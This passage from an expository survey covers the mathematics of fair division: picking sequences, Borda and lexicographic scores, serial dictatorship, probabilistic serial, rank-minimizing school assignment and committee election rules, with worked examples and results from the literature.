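Convex scores give the most weight to the left-hand columns, where alternation does best. Kalinowski and colleagues conjecture that alternation has the highest expected total for every convex score function.

We can reduce the conjecture to a short list of cases. Every convex score function is a constant plus a mixture of the k-Borda functions from the voting simulations. The lexicographic scores 8, 4, 2 and 1, for example, are

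1 + (3, 2, 1, 0) + (2, 1, 0, 0) + 2 × (1, 0, 0, 0).

The weights in the mixture are the differences between successive steps, and they are never negative if the function is convex. So if alternation is best for every k-Borda function, it is best for every convex function.

Two of the cases are settled for any number of items. When k = m − 1, the scores run from m − 1 down to 0, so they are linear and the theorem applies. When k = 1, only favorites count, and any sequence that gives the two people the first two turns is optimal. The person who picks first always gets their favorite, and the other gets theirs with probability (m − 1)/m, the highest possible for someone who doesn't pick first.

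With four items, only k = 2 remains to be checked. Its expected total is the sum of the first two columns of the table, which is 4.67 for alternation, 4.58 for 1221 and 4.5 for 1122. The other sequences do worse, so the conjecture is true for four items. With five items there are two cases to check, and each additional item adds one more.

The evidence for larger numbers comes from computer searches. *A Parallel Elicitation-Free Protocol for Allocating Indivisible Goods* (Huang, Lou and Wen, 2014) lists the best sequences for Borda and lexicographic scores with two people and up to ten items, three people and up to eight, and four people and up to six. Alternation is best in every case. The searches are a fair test of these two score functions in small problems, but they don't cover convex functions in general.

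Nobody seems to have proved or refuted the conjecture since. The case of more than two people also seems to be open, even for Borda scores. Two papers on picking sequences, from 2025 and 2026, mention only the two-person theorem in their reviews of earlier work.

### Everyone names an item at once

Huang and colleagues also studied a procedure without a fixed order. In each round, everyone names their favorite remaining item. Anyone who names an item that no one else named gets it, and people who name the same item draw lots for it.

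For two people, Huang and colleagues found that the procedure's expected total equaled that of the best sequence in every case they computed, and they conjecture that this holds for all convex scores. Under full independence, the procedure has the same expected total as alternation, whatever the scores. If the two people name different items, the round has the same result as two alternating turns. If they name the same item, one of them gets it, as in a single turn of alternation, and by symmetry the expected total doesn't depend on who goes next. So for two people, Huang and colleagues' conjecture is equivalent to the alternation conjecture.

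With three or more people, naming items at once did better than any sequence.

| People and items | Borda, best sequence | Borda, naming at once | Lexicographic, best sequence | Lexicographic, naming at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 people, 6 items | 28.62 | 28.84 | 114.27 | 115.63 |
| 4 people, 6 items | 29.60 | 30.38 | 125.26 | 129.80 |

A likely reason is that when people pick in turn, a person who has lost their favorite may take someone else's. If persons 1 and 2 both want a, person 2 must take another item, which may be person 3's favorite. When everyone names an item at once, person 3 already has that item by the time person 2 turns to a second choice.

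Huang and colleagues conjecture that this advantage also holds for all convex scores. However, a person can end up with nothing if they keep losing the lottery, and someone who knows the others' rankings can gain by naming a less popular item.

### Strategic picking depends on equal steps

Alternation is the best sequence for Borda scores even if two people pick strategically. Kalinowski and colleagues generalize this result incorrectly. They write that, for any utility function, a sequence that reads the same backward and is best under sincere picking is also best under strategic picking, but there is a counterexample with only three items.

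With the convex scores 4, 1 and 0, sincere picking gives an expected total of 7.5 under alternation (121) and 7.33 under 122. If both people know each other's rankings and pick strategically, nothing changes under 122, since person 1 has only one turn and person 2 gets whatever is left. Under 121, person 1 can sometimes do better by delaying a favorite. For example, if person 1 ranks the items abc and person 2 ranks them bca, person 1 takes b, person 2 takes c, and person 1 still gets a. Person 1's score rises from 4 to 5, but person 2's falls from 4 to 1. Averaged over all rankings, the total under 121 falls to 7.17, so 122 now has the higher total.

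The proof for Borda scores reverses the rankings, which also reverses the order of the steps between scores. This leaves Borda's equal steps unchanged but turns a convex function into a concave one. A proof of the convexity conjecture would therefore not extend to strategic pickers unless the scores are linear.

### Similar rankings

We can also relax the assumption of full independence. At the opposite extreme, where everyone has the same ranking, every sequence has the same total for any score function, so alternation is tied for best with every other sequence.

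Between these extremes, rankings are partly alike. With three items and Borda scores, alternation is still best for two people if their rankings are drawn independently from any common distribution. It does at least as well as 112 in every profile. Compared with 122, it gains a point in two kinds of profile and loses a point in one. The losing kind is as likely as one of the winning kinds, because swapping the two people's rankings turns one into the other. The advantage shrinks as the rankings become more alike, and the question is harder with more items.

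### One turn each

Similar rankings have clearer effects in constrained serial dictatorships, where each person has a single turn and takes a fixed number (a quota) of items. Nobody can gain by picking insincerely, because nobody has a later turn to plan for. Under fairly mild conditions, almost no other procedures have this property.

In *Constrained Serial Dictatorships can be Fair*, Bouveret, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) looked for the quotas that maximize the sum, minimum or product of people's expected utilities, under several score functions and several models of how people's rankings arise.

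Borda scores make the calculation simple under full independence. If r of the m items remain when a person's turn comes, each is worth on average (m + 1)/(r + 1) times its Borda score among the remaining items. With seven items, someone who takes the last three expects 8/4 × (3 + 2 + 1) = 12 points.

The best quotas depend heavily on the measure. For four people and ten items, they are:

| Measure | Quotas, in picking order | Expected Borda scores |
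|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3, 3, 2, 2 | 27, 24.8, 15.4, 11 |
| Product | 2, 2, 3, 3 | 19, 18.3, 23.6, 16.5 |
| Minimum | 2, 2, 2, 4 | 19, 18.3, 17.3, 22 |

Maximizing the sum of utilities gives more items to the people who already have the best choice, because late picks are worth less. Maximizing the minimum utility gives the last person extra items to compensate, but the quotas depend on the constant added to every score. If the scores run from 11 to 2 instead of from 10 to 1, the best quotas for the worst-off person are 2, 2, 3 and 3, because the extra point makes the number of items matter slightly more relative to their quality.

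Convex scores instead favor a smaller quota for the first person. Suppose two people divide five items. With Borda scores, quotas of 2 and 3 give both people 9 points on average. In an example from Bouveret and colleagues, the scores are 50, 10, 4, 2 and 1, and the same quotas would give the first person 60 points and the second only 40.2. Quotas of 1 and 4 are better, giving them 50 and 53.6 points.

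The difference becomes extreme when there are many items. For two people and 300 items, these quotas give the worse-off person the most:

| Scores | Independent rankings | Identical rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | 115 and 185 | 88 and 212 |
| Lexicographic | 6 and 294 | 1 and 299 |

With lexicographic scores, a person's top six items hold over 98% of the total value, so the first person is satisfied after six picks. The second person needs nearly everything else for the same chance at their own few favorites. Using Borda scores to set quotas for people with such tastes would leave the second person with far too little.

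More similar rankings also give the last picker more items, because earlier pickers are more likely to have taken what that person wanted. In simulations with five people, 70 items and Borda scores, Bouveret and colleagues also found that as rankings became more similar, later pickers needed more items and everyone's expected utility fell.

They used two models of partly similar rankings. In the Plackett-Luce model, each item has a popularity. Picture a vase that contains balls for each item in proportion to its popularity. A person draws balls one at a time, putting each back, and ranks the items in the order they first appear. The other is the Mallows model, which Ianovski and colleagues also used.

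In the Plackett-Luce model, a person's expected utility depends only on how many items they take and how many were taken before, not on who took those earlier items. The same holds under full independence and under identical rankings, so a program can find the best quotas one person at a time for any of the three measures.

The Mallows model lacks the property. In one example with three people and three items, the third person gets the last item and wants only to avoid their least favorite. The last item is their least favorite 44.0% of the time if the other two people took one item each, and 42.9% of the time if one of them took both. The difference is small, but it means the calculation has to keep track of who took what.

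One method for helping the worst-off person works in both models. It starts everyone with a quota of zero and repeatedly adds one item to the quota of whoever has the lowest expected utility. It records the highest minimum utility reached along the way, because an extra item for an early picker can lower the utility of a later one. The method works for any scores, although in the more complex models it has to estimate expected utilities by simulation. Bouveret and colleagues suggest estimating the scores by asking people to value a list of items, since the right scores depend on what is being divided.

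### Any additive utilities

The most cautious approach is to drop the score function and ask what a picking sequence guarantees for any additive utilities. Celine, Suksompong and Yuen (2026), in *Comparing the Fairness of Recursively Balanced Picking Sequences*, did this for sequences in which everyone picks once per round, except perhaps in an incomplete last round. These include alternation and the order that reverses each round (1221...).

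These are the only sequences that always produce a division that is envy-free up to one item, meaning that if one person envies another, removing a single item from the other's bundle would end the envy. This holds for any step sizes between scores. In each round, a person picks something they like at least as much as whatever anyone else picks in the following round, so only the other person's first pick can cause envy.

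Guarantees for the worst-off person are much weaker. With two people, Borda scores limit how far the minimum utility under alternation can fall below the best possible minimum, but arbitrary utilities do not. Suppose item a is worth 2 to person 1 and 3 to person 2, while item b is worth 1 to person 1 and nothing to person 2. If person 1 picks first and takes a, person 2 gets utility 0, although swapping the two items would give both people positive utility.

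Celine and colleagues therefore compared each sequence only with others that have the same first round. The price of a sequence is the largest possible ratio between the best minimum and the minimum under that sequence. They found that it is the same for all sequences that give each person one turn per round. With n people and at least 2n items, the price is n if the alternatives can have any order after the first round. If the alternatives must also give each person one turn per round, it is at most ⌊log₂ n⌋ + 1, which is 4 for ten people.

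Comparisons that hold for Borda scores can also reverse with other utilities. If two people rank four items identically and have Borda utilities, 1221 gives both of them 5 points, while alternation gives them 6 and 4. More generally, if everyone has identical utilities, alternation is never better for the worst-off person than another sequence that gives each person one turn per round. But suppose the two people value the items as follows.

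| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Person 2 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 3 |

Alternation gives person 1 a utility of 13 and person 2 a utility of 9. Under 1221, they get 8 and 10, so the lowest utility falls from 9 to 8. The rankings are still identical, but the last item is worthless to person 1, so getting the final pick no longer helps them.

The sequences do differ in whether they guarantee each person their maximin share, which is the most a person could be sure of if they divided the items into n bundles and received the worst one. Suppose two people rank four items the same way, and person 2 values them at 2, 1, 1 and 0. Person 2's maximin share is 2, from the bundles {2} and {1, 1, 0}. If they alternate, person 1 takes the items worth 2 and 1, and person 2 gets only 1 + 0 = 1. Under 1221, person 2 gets both of the items worth 1, which is the full share.

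For two people and four items, the picking sequence 1221 guarantees each person at least two thirds of their maximin share, while alternation guarantees only half. In nearly all cases, the person who picks last in the first round has the weakest guarantee, and the best sequences include those that let this person go first in every later round. For two people and eight items, that means 12212121. Alternation is among the worst sequences by this standard. With n people and at least 3n − 1 items, so is reversing the order every round, because the last person in the first round is also last in the third.

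These results are worst cases and alternation's high expected total is an average, so they don't contradict each other. An authority that doubts both equal steps and full independence has a reason to prefer the sequences with better guarantees, because those guarantees don't depend on either assumption.

### Picking sequences as scoring rules

Kuckuck and Rothe proved that every picking sequence is equivalent to a rule that assigns points and then chooses the division with the best combined score. The score function and the way of combining people's scores must be chosen to suit the sequence.

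The proof uses lexicographic scores because these, unlike Borda scores, give every bundle a different total. With four items scored 8, 4, 2 and 1, a total of 10 can only be 8 + 2, so the person has their first and third choices.

Because we can recover everyone's places from the lexicographic totals, we can compare divisions in the order of the turns. For the picking order 1212, we prefer the division in which the best item person 1 receives is higher in their ranking. If the divisions tie, we compare person 2's best item, then person 1's second-best, then person 2's second-best. Sincere picking produces the division that ranks first in this comparison.

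The result also refutes Baumeister and colleagues' conjecture that no scoring rule keeps the remaining people's division the same when others leave. Alternation does, because the remaining people had already failed to get the items that leave, so they pick the same items in the same order as before.

But this proof combines scores in a way designed to imitate a sequence, and nobody would propose it as a measure of welfare. The equivalence fails for the usual measures. Kuckuck and Rothe give a profile of three people and nine items in which alternation produces a division that isn't best by sum, minimum or leximin for any strictly decreasing scores. They leave open whether the conjecture is true for the standard family of measures that runs from the sum through Nash welfare toward leximin.

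## One item or one representative each

Many assignment problems give each person a single thing, such as a dormitory room, a school place or a time slot on a shared machine. Nobody receives a bundle, so it doesn't matter whether the values of items are additive. The other two assumptions remain, namely that every step down a ranking lowers utility by the same amount and that everyone has the same scale.

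Suppose n people share n items, one each. The Borda total is n(n + 1) minus the sum of the ranks people give the items they receive, so the assignment with the highest Borda total has the lowest average rank, as the Borda winner does in an election.

### Two lotteries

Two people with the same ranking can't both have their favorite, so a method that treats them equally has to use chance. Random serial dictatorship puts everyone in a random order, with all orders equally likely. The first person takes their favorite item, the second takes their favorite of the rest, and so on. Nobody can gain by misreporting, as in other procedures where each person has a single turn.

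The probabilistic serial mechanism, which Anna Bogomolnaia and Hervé Moulin proposed, works as if the items were cakes:

1. Everyone starts eating their favorite item at the same speed, one whole item per unit of time.
2. When an item runs out, the people who were eating it move to their favorite among the items that remain.
3. At time 1, everyone has eaten one item's worth in total. The share of an item that a person has eaten becomes their probability of getting it.

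A theorem by Garrett Birkhoff and John von Neumann guarantees that some lottery over ordinary assignments, with one item each, produces these probabilities.

Suppose persons 1 and 2 rank four items abcd, and persons 3 and 4 rank them badc. Under probabilistic serial, persons 1 and 2 eat a while the others eat b. Both items run out at time 1/2, and then persons 1 and 2 eat c while the others eat d. Everyone has an even chance of their first or third choice, and the total is always 12 points, the highest possible. Random serial dictatorship also reaches 12 points if the first two people in the order have different rankings. But a third of the time they have the same ranking, so the second takes the other two people's first choice. The total is then 10, so the average is 11.33.

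This example comes from Bogomolnaia and Moulin. *Social Welfare in One-sided Matching Markets without Money* (Bhalgat, Chakrabarty and Khanna, 2011) uses it along with one that favors random serial dictatorship. In the second example, three people rank three items acb, abc and bac. Random serial dictatorship averages 7.33 points, probabilistic serial gets 7.25, and the best assignment gets 8.

Probabilistic serial is also open to misreporting. Someone who misreports can't get a lottery that is better under every utility function that fits their true ranking, but they may get one that is better under their actual utility function.

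### The worst case with Borda utilities

Bhalgat and colleagues divided the Borda scores by n, so a person's i-th choice is worth (n − i + 1)/n, from 1 for a favorite down to 1/n for a last choice. They compared each method's expected total with the best possible total and looked for the lowest ratio over all profiles.

A simple argument shows that the ratio is at least one half. As in any picking sequence, whoever picks at turn t gets their t-th choice or better. Adding up the turns gives a total of at least

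(n + (n − 1) + ... + 1)/n = (n + 1)/2.

No assignment can have a total above n, so every serial dictatorship gets at least half of the best total, even if the order isn't random. If all rankings are identical, every assignment has a total of (n + 1)/2, so serial dictatorship is optimal.

Bhalgat and colleagues therefore studied profiles in which some assignment gives everyone a choice very near the top of their ranking. For large n, the worst ratio in such profiles is 2/3 for both methods. To see why for random serial dictatorship, compare it with the best assignment. Call a person who is still waiting "unlucky" if every item they like at least as much as their item in the best assignment has gone. When a fraction x of the people have picked, on average at most about a fraction x of the rest are unlucky. The next person is therefore not unlucky with a probability of at least 1 − x, and then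 gets an item worth almost 1. Otherwise they still get at least 1 − x, because only a fraction x of the items have gone. Their expected utility is at least

(1 − x) × 1 + x × (1 − x) = 1 − x²,

and the average of 1 − x² over all turns is 2/3.

The ratio can be this low. Suppose people and items are numbered. Everyone could get the item with their own number, but each person ranks a few random lower-numbered items above it. Early pickers use up the low-numbered items, so a low-numbered person who picks late has lost their own item and must take one far down their ranking.

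For general profiles, Bhalgat and colleagues proved that the ratio is at least 0.66 for probabilistic serial and at least 0.526 for random serial dictatorship. The proof of the second bound has two cases. If the best assignment gives fewer than 77% of people an item from the top 22% of their ranking, its total is at most 0.95n, and random serial dictatorship's total of at least n/2 is 52.6% of that. Otherwise, enough people find a good item on their turn to raise random serial dictatorship's total to about 0.527n.

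They conjectured that 0.526 could be improved, and a more careful use of their own argument is enough to do it. Let u be a person's utility in the best assignment. Someone who picks after a fraction x of the people gets at least 1 − x, and also at least u unless they are unlucky. In the worst case, the unlucky people are always those with the highest u. If a fraction s of people have a lower u than a certain person, that person then adds at least

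1/2 + (u − s)²/2

to the expected total if u is more than s, and at least 1/2 otherwise. Bhalgat and colleagues derived an expression of the same form for probabilistic serial, and its sum is never less than 0.66 times the best total. So for large n, the worst ratio for random serial dictatorship is also between 0.66 and 2/3.

### Where the guarantee fails

These results require everyone to rank all the items. Bhalgat and colleagues also let people list only the items they would accept, and rescaled the scores so that on a list of ℓ items, the favorite is still worth 1 and the last item is worth 1/ℓ. The guarantee for random serial dictatorship then falls to about n^(−1/3), ignoring logarithmic factors.

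Suppose that 10,000 people out of a million are specialists, each of whom lists a single item that no other specialist wants. The other 990,000 people all list the same 100 popular items in the same order, followed by one specialist's item as a last resort, so that each specialist has 99 rivals. The best assignment gives the specialists their items and totals about 10,050 points. Under random serial dictatorship, the popular items go almost at once, so a specialist usually has to pick before all 99 rivals to get their item, and the chance of that is about 1%. Most of the specialists' items go to people who value them at 1/101, and the expected total is only about 250 points.

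A fixed order can be even worse. Suppose there are 500 items and, for each i from 1 to 500, person i lists items 1 through i in that order. Another 500 people each list a different single item. If the first 500 people pick in order, person i gets item i, their last choice, which is worth 1/i. The total is about 6.8, compared with at least 500 under the best assignment.

The guarantee also depends on equal steps. *Social welfare in one-sided matchings* (Filos-Ratsikas, Frederiksen and Zhang, 2014) allows any utilities, normalized so that each person's either add up to 1 or run from 0 for the last choice to 1 for the favorite. In both cases, the fraction of the best total that random serial dictatorship guarantees shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. No method that uses only rankings can guarantee a fraction of a higher order, and neither can any method that gives people no reason to misreport.

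For example, suppose 10,000 people all rank 10,000 items in the same order. With Borda utilities, every assignment has the same total. But suppose person 1 is satisfied only with the top item, person 2 with either of the top two, and so on up to person 100, with any of the top 100. The other 9,900 people are satisfied only with the top item. If a satisfactory item is worth about 1 and any other about 0, the best assignment has a total of about 100. Random serial dictatorship uses only the rankings, which don't show who is easy to satisfy, so it gives each person an equal chance of every item and has an expected total of about 1.5.

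*Improving Welfare in One-Sided Matchings using Simple Threshold Queries* (2021) adds to rankings yes-or-no questions about whether a person values an item above some threshold. When utilities run from 0 to 1, a method that uses only rankings and no randomness can fall short of the best total utility by a factor of order n. One question per person and item reduces this factor to order √n. If each question can depend on earlier answers, order (log n)² questions per person are enough to get close to the best total.

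If utilities have no common scale, rankings don't show who cares most, as in voting. Random serial dictatorship guarantees that person only a 1/n chance of getting their favorite item, which is no better than handing out the items at random.

*Social Welfare in One-Sided Matching Mechanisms* (Christodoulou, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2016) proves that probabilistic serial can lose a factor of order √n in welfare when people report strategically and each person's utilities add up to 1. It also proves that no mechanism can guarantee a smaller order of loss.

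#### Guarantees that don't need equal steps

Bhalgat and colleagues also proved a guarantee that uses no scores. For any benchmark assignment, random serial dictatorship gives, on average, at least about half of the people an item they like at least as much as their benchmark item. No method can guarantee a fixed share above one half for every n. If all n people have the same ranking and the benchmark is a random assignment, the expected share is exactly 1/2 + 1/(2n) under any method. The guarantee holds for every utility function, but it does not limit how much the others lose.

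*Welfare Maximization and Truthfulness in Mechanism Design with Ordinal Preferences* (Chakrabarty and Swamy, 2013) proves that there is always a single assignment with at least half the best total under every score function that people might share. A simple procedure finds one. In round 1, each item goes to someone who ranks it first, if there is such a person. In round 2, each remaining item goes to someone without an item who ranks it second, and so on. After round r, nobody without an item has any of their top r choices still available. So if another assignment would give someone one of their top r choices and this one doesn't, that item has already gone to a person who ranks it in their own top r. The procedure therefore gives at least half as many people a top-r choice as any other assignment does. This is true for every r, and the total under any score function is a weighted sum of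 these counts, so the factor of one half carries over.

For some r, random serial dictatorship and probabilistic serial can give fewer people one of their top r choices than the best assignment does, by a factor of order √n. This matters less with Borda scores, which give equal weight to every r, so bad results for a few values of r make little difference to the total if the results for the others are good.

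### Average rank in large random markets

The worst profiles are rare when rankings are independent. Gao and Zhang (2019), in *Average-case Analysis of the Assignment Problem with Independent Preferences*, assumed that people's values for items are independent draws from one distribution between 0 and 1 with an average of μ. They proved that, for large n, the ratio of the best total to that of random serial dictatorship is on average at most 1/μ, which is 2 for uniform values. The bound is loose because it compares the maximum possible value of 1 per person with μ per person, which even a random assignment gets on average. Someone who picks from r items with independent uniform values expects r/(r + 1), which averages more than 0.99 over 1,000 people picking in turn.

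By this standard, random serial dictatorship is almost perfect in a large market. By average rank, however, it does much worse than the best assignment. Under full independence, the best of r remaining items has an expected rank of (n + 1)/(r + 1) in the ranking of the person who picks it. Adding up the turns gives a formula that the computer scientist Donald Knuth published in 1996. The expected average rank is

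((n + 1)(1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n) − n)/n,

which grows like the natural logarithm of n. With 1,000 people it is 6.5, and nearly a third of the total comes from the last ten people to pick. The last person expects their 500th choice.

The lowest possible average rank doesn't grow in this way. Nikzad (2022) proved in *Rank-optimal assignments in uniform markets* that it stays below 7.75 in large markets, and found it to be about 1.83 in simulations. Ortega and Klein (2022) point out in *The Cost of Strategy-Proofness in School Choice* that an earlier result by Robert Parviainen puts the limit between π²/6 (about 1.64) and 2.

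| People and items | Average rank, random serial dictatorship | Lowest possible average rank | Borda total of random serial dictatorship, as a share of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.2 | about 1.8 | 97.6% |
| 1,000 | 6.5 | 1.83 | 99.5% |
| 10,000 | 8.8 | 1.83 | 99.93% |

The gap in average rank widens as the market grows, but the gap in Borda welfare almost disappears, even though both columns describe the same assignments. With 10,000 items, a gap of seven places is only 0.07% of the length of a ranking, so dividing by n makes it look negligible.

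The economists Yeon-Koo Che and Olivier Tercieux proved a general result of this kind for markets where each person's values are independent draws from a distribution with a highest possible value. In a large market, every assignment that leaves no room for mutually beneficial trades comes close to the highest possible total utility. Nikzad explains that this doesn't contradict his result, because their assumptions don't apply to ranks. The worst possible rank rises without limit as the market grows, and one person's ranks aren't independent because two items can't have the same rank.

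Which column to use depends on why the list gets longer. If a city adds 900 distant schools to its list of 100, getting a seventh choice instead of a second is as bad for a family as it was before. The average rank is the better guide here, because dividing by n would shrink the loss to a tenth. But if the list grows because more apartments are added within the same range of quality, apartments ranked next to each other become more alike, and it makes sense to divide by n.

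For the worst-off person, the gap is large even after dividing by n. In Ortega and Klein's simulations, the worst rank was about 0.63n under a method equivalent to random serial dictatorship in this setting. They estimate that it is only about log₂ n when the average rank is as low as possible, which would be a tenth choice out of 1,000. *Rawlsian Assignments* (2022) studies assignments that make the worst rank as low as possible. With 1,000 people, the expected worst rank under these assignments is at most 9.

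### Rank-minimizing assignment in practice

Ortega and Klein also compared methods using the reported preferences of 10,131 students applying to 244 secondary schools in Budapest in 2015. Hungary uses deferred acceptance, in which students apply down their lists and each school provisionally holds its highest-priority applicants. The other standard method, top trading cycles, lets students trade their priorities at different schools. A student has "justified envy" if a school they prefer to their own admitted someone with lower priority.

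| | Rank-minimizing | Top trading cycles | Deferred acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rank of the students' schools | 1.48 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Worst rank | 5.7 | 14 | 13 |
| Students without a school | 2,559 | 2,508 | 2,704 |
| Students with justified envy | 46% | 45% | 0% |

The rank-minimizing figures are averages over 30 equally good assignments. Rank minimization gives students better choices on average and greatly improves the worst rank, but it ignores the schools' priorities. Ortega and Klein gave a student who listed k schools and got none a rank of k + 1. Leaving out a student who listed one school instead of admitting them therefore adds only one to the total rank, while leaving out a student who listed ten could add ten. As a result, a student may benefit from padding their list with schools they don't want.

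Students can also gain by changing the order of their list. Suppose persons 1 and 2 both rank three schools abc and person 3 ranks them cab. Person 3 gets c, and a coin toss decides which of the others gets a. If person 2 claims to rank them acb, giving them b appears to add an extra place to the total rank, so they get a for certain. This is the same trick as burying a rival in a Borda election. *(Non-)Obvious Manipulability of Rank-Minimizing Mechanisms* (Troyan, 2022) shows that such opportunities exist but are, in a precise sense, not obvious, which suggests that people with limited insight won't find them. Nikzad shows that the lowest average rank is achievable if each person expects the others to report truthfully and considers all of the others' possible rankings equally likely. Ortega and Klein's results for Budapest hardly changed when they assumed that between 20% and 80% of the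 students who could gain by misreporting did so.

Featherstone (2011), in *A rank-based refinement of ordinal efficiency*, calls an assignment rank efficient if no other assignment gives at least as many people one of their top r choices for every r, and more people for some r. Any assignment that maximizes the total score is rank efficient, provided everyone shares the same score function and it strictly decreases with rank. Borda scores are the case with equal steps, where maximizing the total score minimizes the average rank.

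#### Course allocation at Harvard

Average rank can also measure how well a method allocates several items, as long as everyone gets the same number. In *The Multi-unit Assignment Problem*, Budish and Cantillon (2010) studied how Harvard Business School allocated about 9,000 course places to 900 students in 2005–2006. The school used a draft whose picking order reversed every round. They had both the students' submitted rankings and a survey of their true preferences, and they compared the draft with random serial dictatorship, in which each student takes all ten courses at once.

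| | Average rank of a student's ten courses | Students who get their favorite course |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets their top ten | 5.50 | 100% |
| Draft, truthful reports | 7.76 | 83% |
| Draft, actual reports | 8.35 | 60% |
| Random serial dictatorship | 8.94 | 47% |

Misreporting did real harm, but the draft was still better than random serial dictatorship, which gives nobody a reason to misreport. Budish and Cantillon attribute this to the "callousness" of random serial dictatorship, in which lucky students take their tenth choice without regard to whether it is someone else's first. Most students also preferred the draft when Budish and Cantillon assumed lexicographic preferences, so the conclusion doesn't depend on Borda scores. The figures in the published version differ slightly. Nikzad quotes an average rank of 7.99 for the draft and 8.74 for random serial dictatorship.

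### One representative for each voter

Electing a committee is a similar problem if each voter cares about only one member, their representative, except that one candidate can represent many voters. John Chamberlin and Paul Courant proposed electing the committee with the highest total of voters' Borda scores for their favorite member. Burt Monroe's rule also requires all members to represent equal numbers of voters, as nearly as possible.

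Suppose six voters rank four candidates abcd and four rank them dcba, and the committee has two seats. Candidates a and b have the highest Borda totals, with 18 and 16 points. But the Chamberlin–Courant rule elects a and d, so every voter is represented by their favorite and the total is 30 points, compared with 22 for a and b. Monroe's rule also elects a and d, but each must represent five voters, so d represents one abcd voter and the total is 27.

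Finding the best committee is NP-hard under both rules, so researchers look for fast approximation methods. One adds members one at a time, always choosing the candidate who raises the total most. Whatever score function the voters share, it reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best total under either rule. If voters only approve or reject each candidate, no fast method can guarantee more under the Chamberlin–Courant rule unless P = NP.

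Much more is possible with Borda scores. Piotr Skowron, Piotr Faliszewski and Arkadii Slinko analyzed a method that looks only at the top part of each ballot. Suppose there are 20 seats, and a voter is served once the committee includes someone from the top 11% of their ranking. By averaging, some candidate is always in the top 11% for at least 11% of the unserved voters. Choosing such a candidate each round leaves at most 0.89²⁰, or less than 10%, of voters unserved after 20 rounds. The others each have a representative worth at least 89% of their favorite, so the total is at least 80% of what it would be if everyone had their favorite. With 100 seats and a threshold of 3.4%, the same calculation gives more than 93%. The guarantee approaches 100% as the number of seats grows, and a computer can check every possible committee when there are few seats, so a polynomial-time algorithm can get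 as close to the best total as we like.

Monroe's rule is harder to satisfy because the last members must represent whoever is left. The corresponding guarantee for s seats and m candidates is

1 − (s − 1)/(2(m − 1)) − (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/s)/s,

or about 90% for 100 seats and 1,000 candidates.

These guarantees hold because, with equal steps, any place in the top 11% is worth at least 89% of first place, however many candidates there are. Concave scores that run from the same top score down to 0 are at least as high as Borda scores in every place, so the argument works for them too. It fails for steeply convex scores such as lexicographic scores, which make a voter's 110th choice among 1,000 candidates worth almost nothing.

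The guarantees also depend on counting points gained instead of places lost. With 1,000 candidates, a committee that gives every voter their second choice reaches 99.9% of the highest possible Borda total. One that gives every voter their twentieth choice still reaches 98.1%, although voters lose 19 times as many places. Skowron and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm always keeps the number of places lost within a constant factor of the minimum.
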